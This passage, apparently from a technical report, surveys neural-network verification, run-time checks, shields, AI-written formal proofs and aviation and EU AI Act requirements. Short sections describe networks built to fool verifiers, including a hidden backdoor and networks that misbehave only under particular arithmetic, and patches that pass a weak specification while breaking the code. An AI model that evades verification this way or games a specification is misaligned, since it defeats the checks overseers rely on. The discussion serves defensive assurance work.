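Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify larger models, but one layer at a time. They study the simplified networks that researchers train to stand in for parts of a language model that are too complex to interpret. A safety auditor who reads the stand-in needs to know that it computes nearly the same thing as the original. Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to bound the difference between the two over a region that contains rewordings of a sentence. They apply this method to five models, the largest with about 2 billion parameters.

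The proven limits on the differences were large, and they grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger differences in those layers, so loose bounds were not the only cause of the growth. Training the stand-in for one GPT-2 layer with verification in mind cut the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 features most active on the original sentence could be proven to stay in the top 20 after rewording.

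These proofs cover regions that Ladner and Althoff built separately at each layer from sampled sentences. To cover the whole model, each layer's outputs would have to fall inside the region verified for the next layer. For the layer just mentioned, that region was still about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff state that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model and that bounds carried through attention often become too loose to be useful.

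Some of the properties are false, so even better tools could not prove them. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases, and no sound verifier can prove stability for those sentences.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extracts the part of a transformer that performs one narrow task and uses a solver to check claims about that part over a finite list of inputs. In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed ZonoGPT as a step towards bounding large GPT models.

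All of this is far from the decisions people delegate to chatbots. Each word of a chatbot's reply becomes part of the input for the next, so a proof about one prediction does not extend to the whole reply.

### Wrong answers in the contest

If a tool reports a proof, the reader has to trust the tool. Verifiers are large programs with bugs of their own, and the contest caught some of them. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect:

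| Tool | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These counts include cases in which a tool correctly reported that a counterexample existed but failed to supply a valid one. Such cases probably explain most of Agate's total, because its developer, David Shriver, found a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Of the 1,080 safeNLP problems, 662 have a counterexample, and Agate received 661 penalties on that set. The totals do not distinguish these fairly harmless failures from false proofs, which endanger a delegated decision.

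The organisers can recognise a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the false proof earns 10 points. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs, looks for the extremes and reports a proof if they stay within the limits. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", since the search can miss a spike. The contest still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs, including one on a problem that α,β-CROWN had left unresolved. NNV, which placed fifth, also includes a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

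ACT's results on the vision transformers are harder to interpret. ACT received credit for proving all 200 problems, while the overall winner proved 123. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, however, ACT proved 35 claims and the winner proved 127. ACT may have a method that suits these transformers, or it may have a bug. The contest cannot show which, because the designers removed every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and they warn that their set may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. Until someone checks ACT's 200 proofs independently, they are weak evidence that verifiers can handle vision transformers.

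### Problems with known answers

Two problem sets test whether the verifiers answer correctly. Edoardo Manino built one from 100 logical formulas, exactly half of which can be satisfied. Each formula becomes a ReLU network that has a counterexample only if the formula can be satisfied, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Four tools, including the top two, answered all 100 correctly. SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA received one.

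The other set, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers planted where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. A verifier that misses one should return "unknown". PyRAT did this well, with 14 proofs, seven counterexamples and no wrong answers on 60 problems. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the set, found 45 counterexamples and gave 14 proofs, but its remaining answer was wrong.

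One error in 3,165 answers is a good record for a complicated program. But it doesn't give an error rate for proofs in general, because the organisers could check many of the proofs only against the other tools. Several of these tools share methods or even code, so they may share mistakes. The organisers did not score tools against the known answers in 2026, but they plan to explore doing so.

Developers can also test the bounds that a verifier computes for values inside the network. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks every intermediate value against these bounds. In the tent network, suppose a verifier computes an upper bound of 0.4 for ReLU(x − 0.5). Running the network at x = 1 gives 0.5, which exposes the bug even if the verifier's final verdict is right. Like any test, this can miss some faulty bounds.

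### Proving the intended statement

A flawless verifier can still prove the wrong thing if someone translates the specification badly. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, give the example of a network that steers a car in a crosswind. The car stays on the road if the network's output y, the current position reading p and the previous reading q satisfy

−1.25 < y + 2p − q < 1.25

whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. An engineer can understand and check this rule. But the network receives readings rescaled from the range −4 to 4 onto the range 0 to 1, and the verifier has to work with those. In terms of the rescaled readings p′ and q′, the same rule becomes

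2.75 < y + 16p′ − 8q′ < 5.25

for p′ and q′ between 0.09375 and 0.90625. None of these numbers means anything to someone who knows about cars, so a slip in the conversion would be easy to miss. The verifier would then prove a false version of the rule, and the car could leave the road.

Daggitt and colleagues built Vehicle, a language in which the engineer writes the rule once, in metres. Vehicle converts it for the training program, the verifier and the proof assistant that handles the rest of the car. Proof assistants cannot easily replace the verifier. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network anyone has verified entirely inside a proof assistant has a few hundred units, while specialised verifiers handle networks with up to millions.

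### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The computer that runs a network rounds after every operation, which most proofs ignore. With the common 32-bit format, the numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. A computer that adds 1 to 100 million therefore gets 100 million again:

(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

The order of operations thus changes the result, and different processors and software libraries add in different orders. The discrepancies are tiny in an ordinary network, but someone who controls the network's constants can make them arbitrarily large.

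In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built networks whose real behaviour differed radically from what the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues reported. They also hid a backdoor, a pattern in the input that triggers a wrong answer, and the verifier missed it. Very small random changes to the network's constants defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues suspected that others were possible. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found images that broke a complete verifier's robustness claims, even though they had not tampered with the networks.

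Some verifiers guard against this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the limits are certain to contain the exact, real-number output. PyRAT does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that such rounding is not enough, because the deployed network does not produce the exact output. They built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and misbehave only in a particular environment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks.

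How much this matters depends on where the network comes from. A hospital that trains its own network can leave a margin. If the computed dose differs from the exact one by at most 0.001, a proof that the exact dose stays below 0.999 ensures that the computed dose stays below 1. A hospital that buys a network from a supplier it does not trust cannot assume that the difference is small, and would need a proof about the arithmetic of its own machines. Szász and colleagues argue that such proofs are considerably harder to compute.

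The contest rules also have to account for rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules slightly, within a set tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim, another could refute it, and both could count as right. In 2026 a counterexample had to satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise another tool's proof. They computed every output with the same version of the same software. This makes the verdicts reproducible, but as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, a borderline counterexample might fail on a different machine.

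### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verifier can make its proofs checkable too by outputting a certificate, a record of the proof with enough detail for a much simpler program to confirm it.

For the tent network, a certificate that the output never exceeds 1 needs only one split and two numbers:

| Case | Output | Condition, multiplied by 2 | Sum |
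|---|---|---|---|
| Second unit off | 2x | 2(0.5 − x) ≥ 0 | 1 |
| Second unit on | 2 − 2x | 2(x − 0.5) ≥ 0 | 1 |

In each case, the checker adds a number that cannot be negative to the output and gets exactly 1, so the output is at most 1. It also confirms that the two cases cover every x. The verifier may have needed a long search to find the right split and multipliers, but the checker does not repeat it. The check is equally valid whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier, which makes certificates particularly valuable for a tool like Vibecheck.

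Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates of this kind to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. On ACAS Xu, the verifier produced them in almost all cases with minimal overhead. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, designed a common proof format for different verifiers. It records the splits as a tree, and a separate checker confirms that no counterexample remains at the end of any branch. Some verifiers first replace the network with a smaller, simplified one. For these, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, split the certificate into a proof about the simplified network and a proof that the simplification is valid for the original.

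Checking a certificate can take much more computation than writing it. In the tests described earlier, β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases per problem on one network and took two minutes on average. A checker would have to confirm only the final cases, about half of the total. If each took a hundredth of a second, checking would take 17 minutes, eight times as long as the proof. Verifiers are fast partly because they process thousands of cases at once in rounded arithmetic, and a checker that calculates exactly loses much of that speed.

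A certificate removes the need to trust the verifier's code, but the checker's code and the specification still have to be correct. If the certificate describes the network in real numbers, the proof may not hold for the arithmetic the deployed network uses. VNN-COMP did not require certificates in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them for every proof as a longer-term goal.

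## Checking each decision instead of proving the network

A certificate lets a small program confirm a long proof about a network. Engineers can apply the same idea to the network's decisions with a run-time check. They leave the network itself unproved and let an output take effect only if a separate, trusted program accepts it.

Let S(x) be the set of outputs that the specification allows for input x. A check is sound if it never accepts anything outside that set:

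if the check accepts y for input x, then y is in S(x)

If the check is sound, every output it accepts meets the specification, however the network produced it. Someone still has to prove that the check is sound, but the check may be a few lines of code, while the network may have billions of parameters. Unlike a proof about the network, this guarantee still holds after the network is retrained.

The guarantee doesn't cover how often the network will produce an acceptable output. Even a check that rejects every output is sound. If 5% of a network's outputs fail the check, the system needs a fallback for those cases, and the fallback has to meet the specification too. Clipping has a built-in fallback, which is to use the nearest allowed number. Leaving the decision for later can work for a rejected invoice, but an aircraft needs a fallback it can carry out within the next second.

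### Finding an answer and checking it

The approach is most useful when answers are hard to find and easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. With numbers of several hundred digits, the search can take years of computing, while the multiplication takes a fraction of a second. Solutions to any problem in NP can be checked quickly, so the network proposing them doesn't have to be reliable.

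Checking each decision also makes retrying safe, because a failed attempt only uses computing time. If a network finds an acceptable answer in one attempt out of five, and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 89% of the time.

A small change to the specification can remove the advantage of checking each decision. For example, it is easy to check that a delivery route is shorter than 100 kilometres, but usually much harder to check that no shorter route exists.

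### Backup controllers

The Simplex architecture is a standard design for run-time checks in control engineering. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it, a high-performance controller without any guarantee normally runs the machine, and a simple, safe controller takes over when a monitor detects danger. The architecture's inventors wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical systems without risking an accident. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, in which the backup controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

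The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Take the earlier cart with momentum, which must stay between −5 and 5, and suppose each command changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1. A cart moving right at speed v covers another v + (v − 1) + … + 1 units under full braking, so braking can save it only if

p + v(v + 1)/2 ≤ 5

Position 3 with speed 2 fails this test, so the monitor must intervene earlier by rejecting any command that would lead to a state where it is too late to brake.

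In the traditional design, engineers have to prove in advance that the backup is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues removed this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) by checking the backup's plan while the machine is running. For the cart, the computer could simulate obeying the network once and then braking to a stop before each command takes effect. If the simulated cart stays in the safe zone, the real cart follows the command and the computer stores the braking plan. If not, the cart follows the last stored plan, which has already passed the check. Mehmood and colleagues proved the design safe and used it to prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands.

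Intervening also has a drawback. Phan, Grosu and colleagues point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that once a traditional backup takes over, it never returns control to the network. Their version returns control when it is safe, and retrains the network to need fewer interventions. One of their test cases was an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically.

### Shields

A shield overrides individual commands instead of handing control of the machine to a backup. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that can go before the network, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the network, where it replaces only unsafe actions.

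Suppose a badly trained network tells the cart to accelerate to the right at every step. Without a shield, the cart's position goes 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, and it leaves the safe zone on the fourth step. A shield that substitutes the nearest safe command gives this result:

| Step | Position | Speed | Commands allowed | Command applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1, 0, +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1, 0, +1 | +1 |
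| 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | −1, 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | −1, 0 | 0 |

The cart then stays at position 5, safe but making no progress, for as long as the network keeps outputting +1.

Computing a shield means finding every state from which some strategy keeps the system safe, whatever the environment does. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines this as a game between the controller and the environment. If the cart's positions are whole numbers and its speeds are whole numbers from −4 to 4, it has 99 states inside the safe zone, and 59 of them meet this condition. A system with ten variables of 100 values each has 10²⁰ states, which is too many to list.

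Sometimes no action is completely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small grid world where an agent must cross slippery ground beside lava. Before training starts, the program builds a model of the world and calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever ending up in the lava. A threshold then sets how much risk the shield tolerates. In a second world, an adversary chases the agent, and the shield assumes that the adversary plays as well as possible. The experiment compared several thresholds with unshielded training, averaging five runs of each. Because the shield already accounted for the worst case, the agent could learn its task without having to learn by trial and error how to avoid capture.

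If the real cart brakes half as hard as the model assumes, however, the monitor or shield will allow commands that it should block.

### Programs delivered with proofs

Unlike most outputs, a program will handle many inputs of its own. A test run checks only one of those inputs, but a network that writes a program can also write a proof that covers them all, which a proof assistant then checks. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that language models suit this work because their mistakes do no harm, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again.

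*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the largest demonstration so far. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Many libraries already have a fuzz harness, a small test program that feeds random bytes to the library to try to make it crash. The researchers compiled each harness with its library into a single program, and software turned "this program never crashes" into a theorem. Claude then wrote a proof, and the proof assistant Rocq checked it. They did this for 239 harnesses.

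Each theorem covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes. It guarantees that the program ends normally, without memory errors or failed assertions, for every operating system response in the model. The attempts also uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing is unlikely to find because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. When Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the new version.

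*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports proofs totaling 180 million lines, with about 600,000 in a typical proof. Hardly anyone needs to read them, but people do have to trust the harness, the theorem, the proof assistant and the mathematical model of the machine. For comparison, experts spent about twenty person-years verifying the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system.

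The most obvious limitation is that the proofs cover only single-threaded RISC-V programs that run under Linux and contain all their library code. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to a different standard C library. A proof about the RISC-V version doesn't transfer to those versions. Lim and colleagues add that generating proofs needs to become cheaper, and that libraries with shared components should be able to share proofs.

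*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proves security properties of the messaging app Signal's unmodified protocol library in ARM machine code. The proof is 6.5 million lines long and depends on about 26,000 trusted lines. Leip reports a first proof for a complete x86 program, though it assumes one specific model of processor and allows the program to crash during start-up.

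A harder limitation lies in the harnesses. Lim and colleagues illustrate it with a function that copies the next part of a file. When a caller asks for too much, the function limits the request to the length of the whole file instead of the length that remains. The harness reads only once, from the beginning, where the two lengths are equal, so the proof succeeds. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file copies 16 bytes from beyond its end, so the library is unsafe for ordinary use even though the theorem is true.

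Their remedy is a harness that makes any permitted sequence of calls, so a proof covers every program that uses the library correctly. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge. These harnesses are harder to verify because the proof must hold for call sequences of any length.

The checker and the statement it checks can also be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a recent soundness bug in Lean, another proof assistant. The post also shows a plausible formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it lets all three numbers be zero. Lean would reject any proof of that version, but it would accept a valid proof of a misstatement that happens to be true. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes tested a verified compression library with random inputs. The proved code had no memory errors, but the Lean runtime it ran on did,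 and an unverified part of the library also had a bug.

### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) generalise the idea in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. After a model gives an answer, a checking program sends the model queries over one or more rounds, then accepts or rejects the answer. The checker is an ordinary program that people have written and analysed.

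Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a simple example. Suppose the model answers 53 for 212 and 159. It can prove this by supplying the numbers 1 and −1. The checker confirms that 53 divides both 212 and 159, and that

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must divide the left-hand side, so it also divides 53 and can't be larger than 53. Every wrong answer fails the check. For example, 106 fails because it doesn't divide 159, and 1 fails because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so none can equal 1.

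Some checkers use randomness and can make mistakes. To check a claimed product C of two tables of numbers, A and B, a computer can pick a random list r of zeros and ones and test whether A(Br) = Cr. For tables of 1,000 by 1,000, this takes about 3 million multiplications, instead of a billion to recompute the product directly. A wrong C passes each round at most half the time, so it passes 20 independent rounds less than once in a million.

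Amit and colleagues call this chance the soundness error, s. This limit must hold for every input and against any model, even one with unlimited computing power that knows exactly how the checker works. A second number, β, measures how often the system is useful. It is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated source, for which the model gives an answer and convinces the checker. At least β − s of the model's answers are then correct.

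A model can raise β by learning from records of successful proofs, or by attempting proofs and receiving a reward when the checker accepts. In the experiment on common divisors, the best version proved its answer for 96% of inputs, according to a summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. For the other 4%, the user has to try again or find another method.

When the checker can err, the number of attempts needs a limit. If s, the checker's maximum chance of accepting a wrong answer, is one in a million, a model that tries a million wrong answers could have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted.

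### Checking text against written rules

A chatbot's reply comes with no proof, but a program can check it against rules written in logic. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of its Bedrock service, work this way. Most systems instead put the rules into a language model's prompt and ask the model whether the reply complies, an approach that *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) calls "policy-as-prompt". A logic solver reasons more reliably than a language model, but people write rules and replies in ordinary language, so a system must first translate them into logic.

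*PL-Guard* (2026) shows the two points at which this happens. Before deployment, a language model turns the written policy into logical rules. Then, for each conversation, the system reads the user's request and the reply to extract the facts the rules refer to, and the solver applies the rules to those facts.

Either translation can go wrong. Take the expenses rule "staff may book a hotel if the meeting ends late or is far away and a manager has approved it". It has two readings:

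| Reading | Late meeting nearby, no approval |
|---|---|
| (late or far) and approved | Not allowed |
| late or (far and approved) | Allowed |

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a conventional program to catch faulty syntax, contradictions and rules that have no effect. Both readings would pass those tests. The paper uses a language model to judge whether a rule means what its author intended, and that judgment has no soundness guarantee. A person who knows the policy should probably review the rules once.

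The second translation happens too often for that. For example, an employee might write, "We finished around eight, so I've booked a room." If "late" means after 8 p.m., the translator has to decide whether "around eight" counts. If it guesses wrong and states the guess as fact, the solver reasons from a false premise. Translating the message several times and requiring agreement catches random slips, but translators with similar training may share a misreading, just as independently written programs can share bugs.

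The check therefore guarantees only that an accepted reply complies with the translated rules, given the translated facts. Estimating how often the translations are right requires a sample of cases labelled by people.

The second translation is unnecessary when the system checks actions instead of text. To make a payment, an AI agent has to call a payment program with an amount, which is already a number. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, a separate policy engine enforces the finished rules while the agent runs. If the limit is £50, the engine can block a £60 payment without interpreting anything the agent has written.

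### A patch, a dose and a parole decision

Suppose an AI system has to repair the faulty file-reading function that Lim and colleagues describe. The right patch cuts each request down to the bytes that remain. A bad patch could return nothing after the first read. It would pass even a proof over all permitted sequences of calls, because it would never read beyond the end of the file, but it would lose everything after the first part of every long file. To exclude this patch, the specification must also require that the joined parts equal the original file. To guard against such shortcuts, Anthropic and Theorem penalised patches, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited all the changes. With the stronger specification, delegating the repair is reasonable, because a failed attempt leaves the old code in place and wastes only time.

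The inequality from *Vancomycert*, c + K·d ≤ C_safe, can be checked at run time for each drug dose d, so nobody has to verify the network. With the earlier concentration c of 15 and limit C_safe of 20, and a peak rise K of 0.01 per milligram, any dose up to 500 mg passes. If the drug also needs a peak of at least 18 to work, the dose must be at least 300 mg. Checking both bounds also limits the error, because an accepted dose is wrong by at most 200 mg if the right dose lies between 300 and 500 mg.

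Patients differ, though, and K is uncertain. If K could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.015, the upper dose limit must be calculated from the highest value, which gives 333 mg, and the lower limit from the lowest value, which gives 375 mg. No dose satisfies both limits, so the check rejects every dose and a doctor has to decide. Rejection is correct here, but a hospital that expected to delegate most doses would first need to measure K more precisely.

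A parole board decides whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence outside prison. A program can check that the prisoner has reached the eligibility date, that the board has notified the victim, and that any conditions come from the permitted list. For an eligible prisoner, a decision to release and a decision to refuse can both pass all these checks.

Amit and colleagues define correctness by comparison with a known function from inputs to right answers, and parole has no such function. We learn whether a released prisoner reoffends only years later, and we never learn whether a prisoner who was denied parole would have reoffended. A second network could estimate the risk, but its estimate would be another unproved output. A panel could examine each recommendation, but to judge it properly they would have to read the file and weigh the case themselves, which is the work delegation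 was supposed to save.

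## What regulators ask for before a system decides

Aviation regulators have approved autopilots and other automatic systems for decades, so they have unusually exact rules about what a manufacturer must show first.

### Failure rates and ordinary software

For large aeroplanes, EASA's guidance on paragraph 25.1309 of its certification rules ties the permitted failure rate to the severity of the consequence:

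| Consequence of the failure | Highest average rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually many deaths and the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major: possible injuries, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |

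The rates apply to faults such as a failed pump or sensor. Developers do not have to show a failure rate for software, and no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. They instead follow a standard, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), which has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. They write down what the software must do, trace the code to those requirements, and measure how much of the code their tests run. A supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some tests with formal proofs.

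These methods work badly for neural networks, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Nobody can trace one of a network's constants to a requirement, because training sets them all together. Measuring how much of the code the tests run is also nearly useless, since a single test can run all of it. In the tent network with the hidden spike, a test at x = 0.75 runs every line and switches on all five ReLUs, but the output is 0.5, as intended, so the test doesn't reveal the spike at 0.505.

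### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they do without a person. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes three main levels, plus a level 0 for automation with no link to decisions. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* gives the subdivisions:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supplies information | Decides |
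| 1B | Helps with a decision, for example by suggesting a route | Decides |
| 2A | Cooperates by acting automatically, for example adjusting the autopilot | Directs and supervises |
| 2B | Collaborates on shared tasks | Supervises |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Can override it |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Cannot override it |

Delegation therefore begins at level 2. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at level 3B until 2050.

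### Learning assurance

Since engineers cannot check a network line by line, EASA requires evidence about how they built it. It calls this learning assurance, which means taking planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process until there is adequate confidence that the network meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. EASA and the company Daedalean added a second V for learning, which makes a W. Cima and colleagues list the added steps:

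1. Collect and label separate data for training, validation and testing.
2. Choose the performance measures and the network designs to try.
3. Train the networks and select the best.
4. Evaluate that network on the test data, and study how it fails.
5. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. Check that the converted version performs as well as the original.
7. Have someone independent check that the team used the data properly.

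Step 6 matters because the aircraft's computer may round numbers differently, or run a simplified version of the network.

One of EASA's objectives calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds", a probabilistic guarantee that is weak if developers choose the wrong kind of bound. In the *MLEAP Final Report*, a study of the objectives for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues warn that some of the measures behind such bounds correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network that scores better on them may do worse on new data. Testing the network on held-out data avoids this problem.

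Developers must also show robustness. Galibert and colleagues describe the goal as performance that stays stable when the data are noisy or corrupted. This goal is weaker than local robustness, because a network could get 95% of cases right both with and without noise even if many individual answers changed.

Christensen and colleagues argue that statistical testing alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests establishes correctness for every input. But the generalisation objective requires only a probability, which a sample can support. EASA seems more open about how to comply. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is exploring formal methods as one acceptable approach, alongside run-time monitors and automatically generated tests. *ForMuLA*, EASA's study with Collins, found formal methods tools useful but not yet scalable enough.

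Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only networks at levels C and D, trained before deployment on labelled examples. This excludes the greatest risks for now, so the billion-hour target for catastrophic failures doesn't apply to learned functions. Developers also cannot claim a lower level for a network just because it is part of a larger system.

These objectives already have legal force in some projects. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition linked to its rules for small aeroplanes, requires applicants to demonstrate compliance with every learning-assurance objective that applies to their system, but largely lets them choose how. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA gives little guidance on turning assumptions about how an aircraft will operate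 into requirements for a network.

### The proposed rules in NPA 2025-07

In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which would turn much of this guidance into general specifications for levels 1 and 2. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a blog for drone pilots, outlines the draft. The draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in use. For the rest, developers rate the severity of each hazard from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no effect) and estimate its likelihood. Severity and likelihood together determine how much assurance developers must provide. A system that steers an aircraft along taxiways might fall into class H3.

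EASA told Halldale that an organisation would have to define each system's operational domain, meaning the conditions in which it will work, and show that the training, validation and test data represent those conditions. The operational domain corresponds to the input domain of a formal guarantee, although a data set can represent a domain without covering every input in it. The organisation would also have to verify performance and robustness, set measurable indicators, and watch for deviations once the system is in service. Updates would go through a controlled process, so evidence about one version would not automatically apply to the next. EASA mentioned no requirement to prove any of these properties formally.

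The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to part of the plan. Level 2 gives AI some operational authority, but the association told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and cautioned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work.

The rules are still some way from taking effect. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will adapt the general specifications to particular fields, such as airworthiness and air traffic control. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the date for that proposal, but EASA had not published it by September. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on level 3 systems and on reinforcement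 learning, in which a network learns by trial and error.

### The joint industry standard

Regulators in Europe and the United States accept DO-178C for ordinary software. The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are writing an equivalent for machine learning, called ARP6983/ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the working group could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development in an annual report issued that month.

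The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that the draft concentrates on the development process and not enough on the finished network. It wants developers to supply evidence on these points:

- how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data
- the expected error on new cases, and the statistical confidence in that figure
- how much the output changes when the input changes
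- how the network behaves inside and outside its intended domain
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

This is much nearer to a guarantee about the network's behaviour. Expected error is a probabilistic measure, and sensitivity to input changes measures stability, as a Lipschitz constant does. A developer could prove a limit on the sensitivity or just estimate it from tests.

### A network that recommends cruising altitudes

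The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. One such project is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, a compact neural network that suggests altitudes to pilots. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, where a bad suggestion does little harm.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the evidence in the company's initial white paper:

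- the network's design, its purpose and the conditions in which it is meant to operate
- the source and preparation of the training data, and the training procedure
- test results showing that the trained network meets its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this kind of evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved "issue paper". The FAA made no concessions for the network on the grounds that it was only one part of the software.

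The agreement is an important precedent, but it only settles which evidence will count and doesn't approve a product. It also provides little guidance on delegation, because the pilot judges every suggestion. The account mentions tests but no formal proof, although this looks like a good candidate for an error bound measured against the older algorithm.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers far more kinds of decisions. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists uses that count as high-risk, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses credit, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

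Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. They must also protect the system against attacks such as adversarial examples and make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for which the Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans.

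The Act sets no minimum accuracy and does not mention proof. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has fixed in advance. A company could therefore declare that its CV sorter agrees with experienced recruiters 90% of the time, a figure with the same gaps as Doctronic's 99%. Article 13 helps somewhat by requiring the instructions to also describe foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected accuracy. A buyer could learn, for example, that the company had tested the sorter only on applications for office jobs.

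Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, which usually means that someone can step in without having to approve each decision. Systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, are an exception. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so the Act rules out delegating that decision to the system, however accurate it is.

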